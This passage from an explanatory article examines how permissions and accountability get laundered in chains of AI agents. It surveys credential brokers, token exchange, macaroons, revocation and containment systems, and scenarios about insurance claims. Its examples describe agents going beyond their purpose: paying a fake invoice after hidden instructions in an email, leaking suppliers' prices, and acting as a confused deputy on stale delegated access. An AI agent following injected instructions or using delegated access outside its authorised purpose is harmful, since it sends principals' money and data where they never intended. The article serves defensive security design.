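Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that sits between agents and tools, issues a narrower credential at each handover and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with an ordinary shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The gap depends on the size of the simulation and would widen in a larger one. The broker also rejected 200,000 randomly forged tokens, but this is an easy test because modern cryptographic signatures are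 practically impossible to guess.

The simulations didn't include a live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their most useful result may be that each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second. A model takes far longer to produce an answer, so the added delay is a poor reason to leave such checks out.

### Credentials for a chain

Token exchange, defined in an internet standard since 2020, is one way to preserve the origin of a request. Before an agent hands over a job, a central service swaps its token for a new one that names the person whose authority the next agent uses and the agents acting for that person. The payment service could then read from the token that the finance sub-agent acts for the orchestrator, which acts for the principal. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that token exchange records this chain well but only partly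 ensures that permissions shrink, because the central service can issue a new token as broad as the old one. The record also covers only parties that held a token. The outsider who wrote the fake invoice never had one, so the chain would appear to begin with the principal.

Attenuable credentials let an agent narrow a credential without asking a central service. In a macaroon, a design from 2014, the service that issues the credential signs it with a secret key, and each holder can add a restriction:

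signature₀ = H(secret key, identifier)

signatureₖ = H(signatureₖ₋₁, restrictionₖ)

Here H is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Each agent passes on all the restrictions but only the latest signature. The next agent can add "read only" by computing one more signature. The agent after that can't remove the restriction, because it would need the earlier signature, which it never received. The service knows the secret key, so it can recompute the whole chain and detect whether a restriction was removed or altered.

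This prevents an agent from widening its scope, but only if an earlier agent added the restriction. If an orchestrator passes on its macaroon unchanged, the next agent can do everything with it that the orchestrator could. Gallo also points out that a macaroon works for whoever holds it, in any task, unless a restriction ties it to one task. The finance sub-agent in the invoice example could also have ignored the macaroon and used its own payment credential. To prevent this, the payment service would have to require a credential derived from the principal's grant.

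South and colleagues (2025) propose authenticated delegation, which Surapani and colleagues summarise. It links the user, the agent and the agent's permissions, and translates instructions in ordinary language into settings that a person can review. A user who writes "summarise my invoices" might see a list that lets the agent read one inbox until this evening but not send messages or make payments. This makes the original grant of permissions explicit, and every later check depends on that grant. If the list is too broad and the user approves it unread, the later checks will enforce the wrong permissions.

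### Stopping a chain in the middle of a task

A principal may also need to withdraw permission after the work has started. If the principal cancels a task at 10:05 but the token lasts until 11:00, the agents can continue for 55 minutes unless services check for cancellations. Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay, but agents with long jobs then have to renew them more often.

In a branching network, cancelling one link may be better than shutting down an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that removes a link but lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent path authorises it. For example, if a translation agent works for both the sales and legal departments and sales ends its delegation, the agent can still open contracts for legal. But if it uses the access it has through the legal department to finish an old sales request,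 it becomes a confused deputy. Cancelling the link is therefore safe only if each action stays tied to the delegation path its request came through.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a gentler response than cancellation. They distinguish the most an agent may ever do from what it may do now:

Eᵢ(t) ⊆ Dᵢ

The set Dᵢ contains the permissions that agent i received through the delegation chain, and Eᵢ(t) is the subset it may use at time t. In the paper's example, a principal delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, which may read and write a resource. When monitoring software reports a problem with A, C loses permission to write but can still read, although its credential hasn't changed.

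The restriction can also apply up the chain. If C reads malicious content, the system reassesses what B and A may do with the results. Parts of the job that don't depend on the affected agent continue as before. If a required status report is missing or out of date, the system refuses the request by default.

Khan and Syed present a model but no measurements, and they leave detection to other software. If nobody notices the hidden instructions in the invoice until after the payment is made, the model can't reverse it. An attacker might also provoke false alarms to stop a company's agents from working.

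The table shows how far each defence goes against the three forms of laundering.

| Defence | Widening scope | Lost origin | Drifting purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Stops it if each new token is narrower | Preserves it for parties that held tokens | Doesn't stop it |
| Attenuable credentials | Stop it if agents add limits and services require them | Preserve the link to the original grant | Don't stop it |
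| Authenticated delegation | Makes the original limits explicit | Links the agent to its principal | Helps only if the principal spots the danger in advance |
| Revocation | Limits further harm after detection | Doesn't restore it | Limits further harm after detection |
| Chain-aware containment | Limits further harm after detection | Needs a reliable record of it | Limits further harm after detection |

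### Why a valid credential doesn't settle the purpose

None of these credentials would have stopped the manufacturer's agents from revealing its suppliers' prices. The principal had authorised both reading invoices and writing to suppliers, so every credential in the chain allowed both. A credential can list permitted actions, but whether an action is right also depends on why the agent takes it.

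In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) separate four questions about an agent's action: whether the instruction came from an authorised source, whether information flows only where it is allowed to, whether the agent is pursuing the objective the user authorised, and whether this particular action serves that objective. Their example is a command to delete a file, which may be routine cleaning or sabotage depending on the context.

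Credentials and access rules can help answer the questions about sources and information. The other two questions require comparing an action with an aim. Siu and colleagues define ideal functions that would make this comparison, but they acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist. A model could make the comparison instead, but an attacker might mislead it too.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a mandate that records an agent's purpose, scope and duration, and whether the agent may delegate further. Recording the purpose is useful because later agents can read it, but a payment service that receives the words "for routine supplier management" still can't tell whether a given email serves that purpose.

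Rules about combinations of actions are easier to enforce. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that records what happens in a session and rejects forbidden combinations. The manufacturer could forbid agents to write to any supplier after they have read another supplier's invoice. That would have protected the prices, but it would also stop an agent that had processed several suppliers' invoices from sending one of them an ordinary reply. The designers also have to foresee each dangerous combination, and twenty permitted actions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even if their order is ignored.

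A combination rule fails if each agent keeps its own history. One agent read the invoices and another wrote to suppliers, so neither broke the rule alone. The history has to follow the information from agent to agent, which requires shared records and agents that keep the labels when they summarise or rewrite a document.

Surapani and colleagues recommend stricter checks for riskier actions. An agent with a narrow credential could read low-risk data by itself, but a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider would need fresh approval from the principal. The request for approval should show the exact action, the data involved and the sources that influenced it. For the fake invoice, the request would show that an email from an unknown sender had prompted the payment. Fresh approval is probably the best available protection against drifting purpose when the stakes are high, as long as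 requests are rare enough for the principal to read them.

### When nobody seems to have decided

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions that transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. It can become unclear who is responsible in a chain of delegations even when every agent stays within its authority.

Suppose an insurer uses three agents to process claims. The first summarises each claim and, to keep the summary short, leaves out a letter from the claimant's doctor. The second gives the claim a low score because the summary contains no medical evidence. The third follows a rule to reject claims with low scores. A manager then approves 300 rejections in an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The claimant asks who decided to ignore the letter, but neither the manager nor any of the agents made that decision.

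In this example, a permissions check would find nothing wrong. The reverse happened in Microsoft's test, where the attacker used the questionnaire to launder its authority but was still identifiable from the platform's logs as the party responsible. Better credentials would help against the questionnaire attack but would do almost nothing for the claimant.

Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many actions that are each reasonable, with no single decisive step. They distinguish it from a broken attribution chain, in which several organisations lack the shared identities or records needed to trace an outcome. If an outside vendor runs the summarising agent, the insurer may have both problems. Shared logs would fix the broken chain, but the claimant would still have only a complete list of steps that each looked reasonable.

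An investigator can also change one step at a time. If the claim passes when the summary includes the letter, the omission caused the claim to fail. But if the scoring agent would have ignored the letter anyway, restoring the letter changes nothing, and neither does correcting the scoring agent while the letter is missing. The investigator has to correct both to see that each was at fault, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly as the chain gets longer.

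A company can also exploit this on purpose. A manager who wants to pay fewer claims could tell the scoring agent to be strict about missing evidence while knowing that the summaries leave evidence out. Regulators would find no instruction to reject valid claims, so they would do better to look at who knew about the missing evidence and who benefited.

The insurer can reduce the problem by naming one person in advance who answers for rejected claims, however many agents took part. This person needs enough time to examine doubtful cases and the authority to change how the agents work. Without that time and authority, the person can only receive complaints and take the blame.
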